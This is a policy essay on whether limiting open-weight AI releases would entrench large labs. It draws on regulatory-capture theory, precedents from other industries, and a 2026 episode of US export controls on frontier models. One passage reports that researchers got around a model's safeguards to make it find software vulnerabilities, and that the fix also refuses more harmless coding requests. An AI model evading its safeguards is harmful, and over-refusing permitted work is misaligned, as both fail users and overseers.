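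David Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker go further in *Open (For Business)*, a 2023 paper they developed into a 2024 *Nature* article. They accept that open AI can be easier to inspect, reuse and extend, but argue that it leaves large companies in control of computing power, data and skilled labor, and can even strengthen them. For example, Meta created PyTorch, a widely used set of free tools for building models, and Google created a rival, TensorFlow. When outsiders build with a company's tools, the company can more easily absorb their improvements and hire people who already know its systems. Widder and colleagues also accuse companies of using the language of openness to win exemptions from regulation.

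Meta's retreat supports part of this argument, because developers who relied on Llama had no say in whether Meta would publish a successor. The rise of Chinese models supports it less well, because DeepSeek and Moonshot are much smaller than Google or Meta and took a large share of use within two years. But their models still run mostly on chips and servers that other companies control.

This critique weakens the claim that openness is enough to prevent concentration, but it doesn't show that limiting release would be harmless. Under a limit, large companies would keep their data centers and staff, while outsiders would lose access to weights they had been able to use. But some developers are already closing their models, so if open releases fell after a new rule, it would be hard to tell how much of the fall the rule had caused.

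### No broad ban to learn from

No country has imposed a broad ban on open-weight models and then measured what happened to its market. Usage figures record what customers choose while open models are available, so they can't show what closed labs would charge after a ban, or how many customers would keep running old copies on their own servers.

The closest recent case involved a closed model, Anthropic's Fable 5, which US export controls made unavailable for three weeks in June 2026. According to The Economist, this led many companies to try open models. After Fable 5 returned on July 1, its daily use on Vercel's gateway recovered almost exactly to its previous level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it. The earlier users may have found substitutes they preferred, or few teams may have adopted Fable 5 by June because it was new. Vercel's figures don't show where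 the earlier users went.

A permanent ban on open weights would be much harder on customers than the loss of Fable 5. Customers who lost Fable 5 could switch to other closed models or to open ones hosted by dozens of companies, and they could expect Anthropic's model to return. Under a ban, law-abiding customers would lose every host of open models at once, and the closed labs would set their prices knowing this.

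## What did licensing and compliance rules do to competition in other industries?

Because no country has banned open-weight models and measured the result, people who argue about release limits often reason from other industries. In American airlines and trucking, officials decided how many companies could compete, and prices fell after officials lost that power. Rules that require tests, qualifications or data protection had more mixed effects. They drove some suppliers out, but a few also gave buyers a reason to trust those that remained.

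### Stigler's theory of regulation

Much of the suspicion of AI licensing goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry normally acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit, and that rules that really hurt the regulated companies are exceptions. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although writers on capture nearly always cite it.

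Stigler listed four things an industry can get from a government: cash, control over who enters the market, action against substitutes, and help with fixing prices. The drawback of cash is that every new company can claim a share. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year. He estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to refiners as the quota, but they would have had to share it with every new refiner. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry.

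A closed lab that wants limits on open models is most like an industry that wants the government to restrict a substitute for its product. Butter producers wanted governments to suppress margarine, and railroads wanted them to restrict trucks. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, because it could then compete with the railroad. A truck that served only one station could carry 14,000 pounds.

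Companies can win such rules in a democracy because the gains go to a few firms while the losses are spread across the whole public. Suppose a rule costs 100 million people $10 each and gives five companies $200 million each. Few people would spend time fighting a $10 loss, but each company would hire lobbyists to secure its $200 million. ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication, traces this reasoning to the economist Mancur Olson.

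Stigler's evidence was thin. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where trucks threatened railroads less, and where the highways were better. His results for occupational licensing were weaker. He expected states to license an occupation earlier if it was large and its members lived mostly in cities. Every statistically significant result fit this prediction, but more than half of the results weren't significant. A critic in ProMarket calls the analysis crude and objects that two brief case studies can't support a general theory of regulation.

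Stigler also observed that occupations with a national market, such as engineering and college teaching, had no licenses or only partial ones, because employers could recruit from another state if one state's workers became too expensive. This complicates applying his theory to AI, since an American AI license would have the same weakness as long as buyers could download foreign models.

He also found that politics favors small companies more than markets do. Under the oil quota, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily oil use, and the largest only 3.8 percent. AI laws similarly favor smaller developers, because the heaviest duties in the EU and California start at computing thresholds that most developers never reach.

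### How far an industry's influence goes

*Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (Peltzman, 1976) explains why regulated companies don't all charge monopoly prices, as they would if industries could simply get the rules they wanted. A transfer to an industry provokes opposition, and quieting that opposition uses up resources. Politics therefore limits both how much the winners gain and how many winners there are.

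In Peltzman's model, an official picks a price, p, to get as much political support, M, as possible. Support falls as the price rises, because consumers object, but it grows with the industry's profit, π, which itself depends on the price. The official does best where

(∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp) = −∂M/∂p

The left side is the support gained from the extra profit that a slightly higher price brings, and the right side is the support lost among consumers. At the monopoly price, profit is at its peak, so dπ/dp is zero and a small price cut barely reduces industry profit. An official who cares at all about consumers will therefore choose a lower price.

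Suppose a product costs $2 per unit to make and buyers purchase 18 − p units at a price of p dollars. A monopolist would charge $10 and earn $64. At a price of $8, it would earn $60. The lower price saves consumers 20 percent per unit but reduces the industry's profit by only about 6 percent.

Peltzman inferred that officials gain most from regulating industries that are either very competitive or natural monopolies, because an oligopoly's price is already close to the one officials would choose to balance support from producers and consumers. By the same reasoning, closed labs have the most to gain from a release limit when open models have pushed prices close to cost, and less reason to lobby for a limit when they already earn comfortable margins.

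*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews the research that followed. It defines capture broadly as any process by which special interests affect what the state does, and narrowly as a regulated monopoly's manipulation of its own regulator. It also covers models of a legislature, an agency and a company. The company knows its true costs, the legislature doesn't, and the agency sometimes finds them out. An honest report from the agency would let the legislature set a lower price, so the company may offer the agency's staff something, such as a future job, to keep quiet. The legislature must reward honest reports at least as well as the company rewards silence, or give the agency less discretion. An AI regulator that depended on labs to explain what their models can do would face a similar problem.

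### Capture, accidental barriers and convenient rules

People who say that a rule "entrenches incumbents" may mean different things. Capture means that an industry influenced officials and the public got a worse rule as a result. An accidental barrier is a rule that keeps newcomers out although nobody intended it to. A rule can also suit incumbents without any lobbying and without keeping anyone out, for instance because it requires tests they already run. A record of meetings between a lab and a senator is evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that anybody left the market.

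California's 2018 privacy law shows how easily claims about industry influence on a law get mixed up with claims about its effect on competition. Legislators rushed the law through to head off a ballot initiative funded by a wealthy real estate developer. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), lobbyists and industry insiders helped draft language that softened it. That is influence, and probably capture if the public would have been better off with the stricter version. Dickinson also argues that large firms could absorb the compliance costs more easily than small ones. This would be a barrier to competition even without lobbying, but proving it requires data on which companies left the market. An early draft also gave dominant platforms room to argue that the law did not cover their practices, which helped them regardless of who wrote it.

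Different groups can want the same rule for opposite reasons. In the economist Bruce Yandle's story of "bootleggers and Baptists", Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support it because it stops legal sellers from competing with them. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited regulation, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists. The comparison may explain how a rule passes, but a rule that bootleggers profit from can still be good for the reasons the Baptists give.

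Writers often assert regulatory capture without proving it. In the conclusion to their 2013 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Moss and Carpenter say that compelling evidence no longer supports the older, more extreme diagnoses, and that capture comes in degrees. Elsewhere in the book, Carpenter asks anyone who alleges capture to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's wishes, and show that the industry's efforts caused the move. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's review of the book, calls capture a "rather undisciplined political idea".

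By this standard, OpenAI's 2023 call for licensing was at most attempted capture, because Congress never created a licensing agency. Anthropic's 2026 proposal to let the government block unsafe models was also at most an attempt.

### Airlines and trucking

From 1938 to 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. Stigler pointed out that it had never let in a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline). A Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy reported in 1975 that since 1950 the board had received 79 applications from companies wanting to enter scheduled service and had granted none.

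The board had no power over flights within a single state, so economists could compare fares with and without its rules. In the mid-1970s, a 338-mile flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost about $19, while a 339-mile flight from Chicago to Minneapolis, under the board's rules, cost about $39. California's good flying weather and very busy routes probably explain only part of the gap.

Congress voted to end the controls in 1978. Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston later estimated that fares in 1993 were 22 percent lower than they would have been under regulation. This figure is rough because nobody knows what the board would have done over those 15 years. Fares had also been falling before 1978 as aircraft improved.

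Airline regulation raised fares without making airlines especially profitable, because airlines that couldn't cut prices spent much of the money competing with extra flights and better meals. Passengers paid less after deregulation, because airlines could undercut one another and enter one another's routes. Fares fell even though most of the new airlines of the early 1980s failed or merged, and four companies now carry more than two thirds of domestic traffic. Looking only at market concentration would miss much of that benefit.

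The Interstate Commerce Commission began licensing trucking companies in 1935. Stigler showed that the number of licensed carriers steadily declined while the freight they hauled grew immensely, even though the commission received more than 5,000 applications a year. In the 1950s, courts ruled that fresh and frozen poultry were farm products, which were exempt from the commission's control. Rates for hauling poultry fell by about a third within a few years.

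Trucking licenses were valuable enough for companies to buy and sell them before a 1980 law made them easy to get. That year, accounting standards required trucking companies to write off the value of their licenses. By 1990, the number of carriers had more than doubled, to over 40,000. Drivers had shared in the gains from restricted licensing, and Nancy Rose found that the wage advantage of unionized drivers fell from about 50 percent to under 30 percent after deregulation.

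Stigler's theory doesn't easily explain these reforms, because most airlines, most trucking companies and the truckers' union fought deregulation and lost. Moot (2004) notes that the political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk thought the reforms had restored confidence in American government. So organized industries don't always win, but by then the airlines had kept new competitors out for 40 years and the truckers for 45.

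### Licenses for workers and permits for hospitals

An occupational license sets a standard that anyone may try to meet, whereas the airline board limited how many companies could compete. About 5 percent of American workers needed a state license in the early 1950s, and more than a fifth do today. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger (2013) found that licensed workers earned about 18 percent more than similar unlicensed ones, though some of them may have been more skilled. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung (2019) compared places on either side of state borders where only one state licensed an occupation, and estimated that licensing reduces the number of people in an occupation by 17 to 27 percent.

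This loss could be worthwhile if licensed workers did much better work, but most studies find little improvement. In one of the exceptions, Mark Anderson and colleagues found that deaths among mothers fell by roughly 7 percent in states and cities that began to license midwives between 1900 and 1940, when many midwives had no training.

Hospital permits are closer to the airline rules. Under certificate-of-need laws, a hospital that wants to open or add a service must first convince the state that the area needs it, and existing hospitals can often object. New York passed the first of these laws in 1964, and a 1974 federal law pushed nearly every other state to follow. Supporters hoped the laws would save money, because they believed hospitals would fill any beds they built and bill insurers for them. Congress repealed the federal law in the 1980s, but about 35 states still have some version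 of these laws.

Thomas Stratmann and Christopher Koopman (2016) found that states with certificate-of-need laws had 30 percent fewer hospitals per resident. The states differ in other ways, so the laws may not have caused the whole difference.

The evidence on patients' health is less clear. A 2002 study in *JAMA* found that elderly patients were about 20 percent more likely to die after heart bypass surgery in states without these laws, perhaps because hospitals there performed fewer operations and had less practice. Most later studies did not confirm this. After Pennsylvania dropped its law in 1996, David Cutler and colleagues found that new heart surgery programs shifted patients toward better surgeons. The benefit about equaled the cost of setting up the extra programs.

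The airline and hospital cases are a poor guide to the AI laws and bills now under discussion, none of which makes approval depend on whether the market needs another model. An AI license would look more like a midwife's license, which requires applicants to meet a standard. But if that standard required developers to be able to recall their models, no open-weight release could qualify, because developers can't recall weights that others have downloaded.

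### European privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on May 25, 2018. It doesn't require companies to get a license, but they need a legal basis for using personal data and risk fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover. Like the current AI laws in Europe and California, the GDPR mostly imposes duties on companies that are free to enter the market.

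In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics, before and after that date. A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and the vendor market's HHI rose by 17 percent. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained the most.

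Both changes had disappeared in the market as a whole by the end of 2018. They lasted only among advertising vendors, whom regulators were watching most closely. So the precedent that Azoulay and colleagues cited for AI is real, but narrower than one would think from the 17 percent figure.

Small vendors may have lost ground because of the risk they posed to their customers, as well as the fixed cost of compliance. A website could get into trouble for what its vendors did with visitors' data, so a cautious owner had reason to keep Google and drop a company it knew little about. Official warnings about open models could have the same effect if a bank's lawyers decided that a well-known closed lab was the safer choice.

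Rebecca Janssen and three co-authors found a much larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and the number of new apps fell by half. Users didn't necessarily lose a third of what they valued, because the count gives a flashlight app with 50 users the same weight as a popular game.

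To estimate the loss to users, the economists modeled how people choose apps and when developers launch them. In their model, the law reduces both app use and the benefit people get from apps by about a third in the long run. The loss is so large partly because developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so launching fewer apps also produces fewer successful ones. The estimate leaves out the value of better privacy, so we can't judge from it whether the law was worth having.

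Dickinson cites the app study as evidence that the GDPR has hurt innovation. That study is probably more useful for open weights than the vendor study. Most small developers who adapt existing models probably earn little or nothing, so they resemble app makers more than frontier labs. Many of them might stop if every modified model required its own compliance work.

### Drug approval and trust

People who want governments to approve AI models before release usually compare them to prescription drugs. A 1938 American law required companies to show that new drugs were safe, and a 1962 law required them to show that the drugs worked. Congress passed the second law after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale. An examiner at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to approve it in the United States.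 *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) treats the disaster as an example of why the public needs regulators who can resist an industry.

The stricter law also reduced the number of new drugs. In a 1973 study, Peltzman reported a fall from about 40 a year to about 16, and he found little sign that the missing drugs would have been the useless ones. Drug development also slowed in other countries, though by less, so the law was probably responsible for only part of the decline.

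*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) shows that drug approval can favor established companies even when they haven't captured the regulator. In the paper's model, the regulator learns about each new drug gradually from uncertain evidence. It has reason to wait for more evidence, because approving a dangerous drug would damage its reputation and an approval is hard to take back. But patients press for approval, especially when they have no other treatment. The first drug for a disease gets through relatively quickly, and the second waits longer because the need is less urgent. Large companies that have submitted many drugs may also have an advantage, because the regulator already knows their work.

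A regulator that behaved this way would probably delay open-weight models longer than closed ones, because no one can withdraw weights once they are published. Closed labs would benefit even if they had never lobbied for the rule. But an open model might benefit from being second. A second drug brings its own side effects, but a second open model with no new capabilities adds little danger once people have the first, so a regulator that looked at marginal risk would have reason to approve it faster.

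Approval can also make a market larger. Suppose half of the drugs for an illness are worth $100 to a patient and half are worthless, but patients can't tell them apart. An average patient would pay at most $50. If the drugs that work cost $60 to supply, their makers will leave the market. Once a regulator removes the worthless drugs, the others can sell for up to $100. Carpenter, Justin Grimmer and Eric Lomazoff (2010) argue that approval systems give buyers this kind of confidence in what they are buying, and they extend the argument to licensing and financial regulation.

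American meat exporters had a similar problem in the 1880s, when Germany, France and other countries banned American pork because they feared it carried parasites. Congress introduced federal inspection in 1890 and 1891, and Germany and several other countries lifted their bans soon afterward. Inspection greatly benefited the large incumbent packers in Chicago, which depended on exports, but it also gave foreign buyers a good reason to buy American pork again.

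Official testing could similarly help open models win over cautious buyers such as banks and hospitals, and a good result might help an unknown open-weight developer more than it would help OpenAI. But drug approval mainly protects the patient who takes the drug, while the greatest fears about open weights concern attacks on other people. Most buyers won't pay extra for a model that is harder for strangers to misuse.

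### Capture in AI policy so far

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) reports on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, about whether the AI industry had captured American policy. The interviewees were experts in government, universities and civil society, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose models. Most did not think capture had happened. The majority worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none at all, the opposite of what critics of licensing fear.

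Only three interviewees talked about companies using AI policy to hurt competitors. One thought AI developers weren't trying to build regulatory barriers because they hadn't yet commercialized their products. That reason is out of date, since businesses now spend billions of dollars a year on access to models. An economist said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. This is a good point about frontier developers, but it doesn't apply to small companies that adapt existing models. A former congressional staffer described a more plausible strategy, in which a large company asks lawmakers to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to spend money to catch up.

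The interviewees mostly described influence through persuasion. They mentioned agenda-setting, such as framing regulation as a gift to China, in 15 of the 17 interviews and direct lobbying in 13. They disagreed about how much it matters that officials move between government and industry. Chicago Booth notes that critics of this "revolving door" have relied largely on anecdotes, although researchers have begun to collect data.

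Open-weight developers lobby too. Two interviewees mentioned Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O had been a high-level French official. According to Wei and colleagues, he lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Another interviewee said companies had tried to weaken the Act by stretching its open-source exemption. If this was capture, it benefited open models. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of capture, since the accusation can serve their own interests.

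Birhane and colleagues identified 27 ways in which companies influence regulation and looked for them in 100 news articles, mostly from Reuters, about the AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. They found 249 examples, most often attempts to shape public debate or avoid existing laws. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

The count covers what journalists reported about four prominent events, so it can't show how common capture is, and the paper doesn't claim that it does. It also defines capture so broadly that a company publicly arguing against a rule may count as an example. The count does support the interviewees' view that the industry has mostly pushed for weaker rules.

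Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, expects AI safety rules to be especially vulnerable to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than officials do, and a few firms have most of the money. Metcalf describes the harms that captured rules could cause and criticizes several proposed remedies. The argument is about what could happen, which is consistent with the finding that little of it had happened by 2024.

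In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball doubts that technology companies are the main danger. He says the industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades. His only support is a footnote to an article by Lina Khan about how Amazon worked around antitrust law. The article is weak evidence about what a whole industry lobbies for, because it shows how one company used existing rules.

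There are also counterexamples. In March 2021, Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that internet platforms should keep their legal immunity for users' posts only if they had systems for removing unlawful content. Facebook already had such systems. Critics said that small sites would struggle to build them, although Zuckerberg suggested adjusting the standard to a platform's size. In 2023, OpenAI proposed AI licensing. Dickinson cites a March 2025 letter in which OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-controlled" and recommended that the US government ban its models. OpenAI may have been sincerely concerned about security, but it was also asking the government to act against a cheap substitute, as the railroads had done with trucks.

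Ball is more convincing about industries outside AI. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies may lose business to AI, and a central regulator would give them one place to lobby for restrictions. They could, for example, demand that a licensed professional check an AI system's work. Such rules would probably slow the adoption of both closed and open models, so they could protect these professions without helping the leading labs.

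### How close the comparisons are

The table compares these industries with open-weight release by how much a supplier must spend before selling anything, whether officials can undo a mistaken approval, how bad the harm could be, and whether customers had a free alternative. The last column is a judgment of how similar each case is overall. Drug approval is the best guide to tests for frontier models, and the GDPR is the best guide to the costs that small developers would bear. None of the rules in these cases stopped people from copying a useful product almost for free, as a limit on open weights would. American export controls on encryption software came closer to doing so.

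| Case | Fixed costs | Can officials undo a mistake? | Size of possible harm | Free substitute | Likeness to open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | Very high to train a frontier model, low to adapt one | No, copies remain in use | Disputed, possibly very large | Open weights are the free substitute for closed models | – |
| Airline entry control | High | Yes, by withdrawing the right to fly | Small, since another agency handled safety | None | Low |
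| Trucking entry control | Low | Yes, by revoking the license | Small, mostly road accidents | None, though companies could use their own trucks | Low |
| Occupational licensing | Low to moderate | Mostly, by revoking the license | Usually one client at a time | Sometimes, by doing the work oneself | Low |
| Hospital permits | High | With difficulty, once a hospital has opened | Moderate: wasted money, perhaps worse surgery | None | Low |
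| GDPR | Low for apps, higher for large vendors | Partly, since leaked data can't be recalled | Moderate for each person, but affects millions | Often, including free services from Google | Medium, closest for small developers |
| Drug approval | Very high | Partly, since a recall can't heal injuries | Large, with thousands of victims | Rarely | Medium, closest for frontier models |

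## How much power do limits on release give to governments?

An official who can delay a product can demand something in return for approving it. Suppose a new AI model would earn a company an extra $100 million a week, and an official can hold it back for four weeks without giving reasons. The company would gain by accepting any demand that costs it less than $400 million. Even if it were sure of winning in court, a ruling six months later couldn't restore the lost sales. The demand might concern security, but it might also concern what the model tells people about politics, which customers get it first, or how strongly the chief executive criticizes the government.

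This leverage depends on how much discretion officials have. If a law lists the tests a model has to pass and gives officials ten days to check the results, a company that passes can ignore any other demand. Competition between labs adds to the leverage, because rivals may overtake a leading model within months, and a four-week delay uses up much of the time in which its developer can charge a high price.

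In the summer of 2026 the US government showed that it already had some of this power, without any new law from Congress.

### From the June order to the August framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. Under the order, developers may voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and officials may help choose those partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

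A White House official later cited the order to show that companies need no permission to release a model, but the clause means only that this section of the order creates no licensing power. Agencies keep whatever powers they have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations that defend important software. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an Axios report cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so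 it turned both models off for everyone.

Commerce cited its authority to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and its authority to require a license where an export might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds no precedent for using these authorities against every foreign person. Commerce had also never treated remote use of an AI model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet did not count as an export.

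Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises the same doubt. Fable's users send prompts and get answers but never see the weights or the source code. Commerce could reply that users can distill a model by collecting enough of its answers, but under its own rules, showing a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from the program. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

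OpenAI was then preparing to launch GPT-5.6, and two White House offices asked it to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed. From June 26, customers who wanted early access needed government clearance, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). Sam Altman told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement.

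Also on June 26, Commerce let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, in a letter to Anthropic from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required," according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored public access to Fable on July 1.

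OpenAI's turn came a week later. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing group inside the Commerce Department, examined GPT-5.6 while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 7 that the administration had given the company a green light, and the model went on general release on July 9. A White House official objected to the phrase "green light," telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

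The administration finished its voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose the contents or who had seen them, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It previewed the text to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). In a September 9 letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) helped lead, 28 organizations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the president to publish the framework. They warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the text. It was still secret on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner,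 2026).

An open-source developer left out of the preview can't tell which capabilities would bring its next model under review or how long a review might last, while a rival that has read the framework can plan for both. So the secrecy gives large labs an advantage even if the framework's terms are neutral.

### Did this amount to licensing?

Adam Conner makes the fullest case that the US government now has a licensing regime for AI models, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that the administration's steps created this regime together, though no single step did, because the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The government had just forced a competitor's best models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a government request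 as an order.

Conner worries about what a president could do with this power in secret, and gives three hypothetical examples. The government could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. It could hold back one company's model while letting through a model from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Or it could make certain content a condition of release. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

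The administration's reasons were about security. It had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and make the model find software vulnerabilities. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. A source said the administration made its request to OpenAI because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

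Those fears had a basis, since by Anthropic's own account Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The bypass itself looks less alarming. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its small and much older Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working exploit that Amazon's researchers had obtained. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Even if it is correct, officials could reasonably fear that someone would find a worse bypass before agencies had patched their systems. The controls ended on June 30, which at least fits that explanation, because the June 2 order had given agencies 30 days to take their first cyber-defense measures.

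A grudge against Anthropic is harder to rule out, because in February the Defense Department had designated the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over a contract for classified systems. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that this history led some people to suspect that the government was targeting Anthropic. OpenAI's treatment is some evidence against that, since it was on better terms with the White House and still had to hold back its model for 13 days. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order three days after its own.

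The government did get concessions. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The company promised officials earlier access to new models, faster reports of misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this extended work already under way, so not all of it was offered in exchange for getting Fable back. According to Fortune (2026), Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and said OpenAI had made many changes.

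Everything Anthropic disclosed concerned security, and no public evidence shows that officials asked either company for political favors. But outsiders may be unable to tell a change that fixes a security flaw from one made to please an official unless the government publishes what it asked for and why.

For 18 days, then, Anthropic literally needed a license. Lutnick said that Commerce had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Whether OpenAI needed one depends on what would have happened if it had refused, which only the officials involved could know. The best evidence that the system is voluntary would be a company that turned down a request and launched its model without repercussions. Anthropic seems to have turned down a request and launched its model, but it faced the 18-day license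 requirement.

### Why the controls worked on closed models

Both companies kept their weights private, so Anthropic could withdraw Fable worldwide in one evening. If it had published the weights on June 9, it could not have recalled the copies people downloaded before the letter arrived. The government's legal power would also have weakened, because, as the Harvard Law Review essay points out, export rules exempt software that is already widely available.

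Before publication, the legal position is nearly the opposite. According to the same essay, giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology, which makes it much easier to classify as an export than a model's answer to a prompt is. An official who wants to pressure an American open-weight developer therefore has to act before the release and gets only one chance. That gives a cautious official another reason to delay an open model longer than a closed one.

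The government gained its leverage in June without limiting open weights, which complicates the claim that such limits give power to the state. It needed only a few companies that were subject to American law and could each switch off their own model.

But the episode also supports the claim, because if open models disappeared, almost every user would depend on a company that could receive such a letter. The claim's defenders seldom put this argument first. Many companies that lost Fable in June tried open models, which were weaker, but Commerce couldn't turn off the copies. In July, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 without needing approval from the U.S. government.

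Open weights limit the state's power over ordinary AI use more than its power over use of the most capable models. Most users of a model as large as K3 rely on a cloud company to run it, and officials can order an American cloud company to stop. It would be much harder for them to find everyone who runs a small model on a laptop.

### Encryption controls in the 1990s

The closest precedent for a limit on open weights is the US government's attempt to control encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the key can read them. For much of the 1990s, the government classed strong encryption as a munition. Anyone who wanted to send it abroad, or post it online where foreigners could download it, needed a license, from the State Department until 1996 and from the Commerce Department after that.

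Companies could generally export products with short, 40-bit keys, so Netscape sold a weaker browser abroad than the secure one it sold in the United States. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible values, and in 1995 a French student found one such key in eight days by trying values on borrowed computers.

Officials used the licenses to bargain. From the end of 1996 they let companies export 56-bit products for two years if the companies promised to develop "key recovery," which would let the authorities obtain users' keys. The Clinton administration wanted key recovery in products sold to Americans as well, but no law required it. Since companies preferred to make one product for all markets, control over exports gave officials influence over what Americans could buy.

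In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he needed a license, and he sued in 1995. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him, two to one. The majority held that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, so the license requirement was a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication. They found it unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no adequate deadline for a decision or review by a court.

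Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter containing the code, but would need a license to export it in electronic form. Junger lost in 1998. In April 2000 another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects source code. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when they judge the government's reasons for regulating it.

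Neither case produced a final ruling against the controls. The San Francisco court withdrew the panel's decision so that more judges could rehear Bernstein's case. Before they did, Commerce changed its rules in January 2000 to let people post encryption source code if they notified the government. Junger's case went back to the lower court because of that change, and a judge dismissed what remained of Bernstein's in 2003. The lawsuits put pressure on the government, but foreign competition and lobbying by American software companies probably did at least as much. The Legion LegalTech suit may also end without a final ruling, since Commerce lifted the Fable order a week after the company sued.

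Encryption controls handicapped the leading American firms rather than entrenching them, because foreign competitors could sell strong encryption while American companies could not. A purely American limit on open weights might likewise help Chinese developers more than OpenAI, unless it also kept Chinese models out. The comparison is weaker on safety, because encryption mainly protects its users, and officials feared they would no longer be able to read messages, whereas a capable open model may help someone attack a power grid.

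### Are model weights speech?

Bernstein and Junger won protection for source code that people can read. Nobody can read trillions of weights and learn what their author meant. Weights are more like compiled code than source code, and the majority in Bernstein's case expressly left open whether compiled code is protected. The argument for protecting weights is that researchers publish them to share their results, and other researchers study them.

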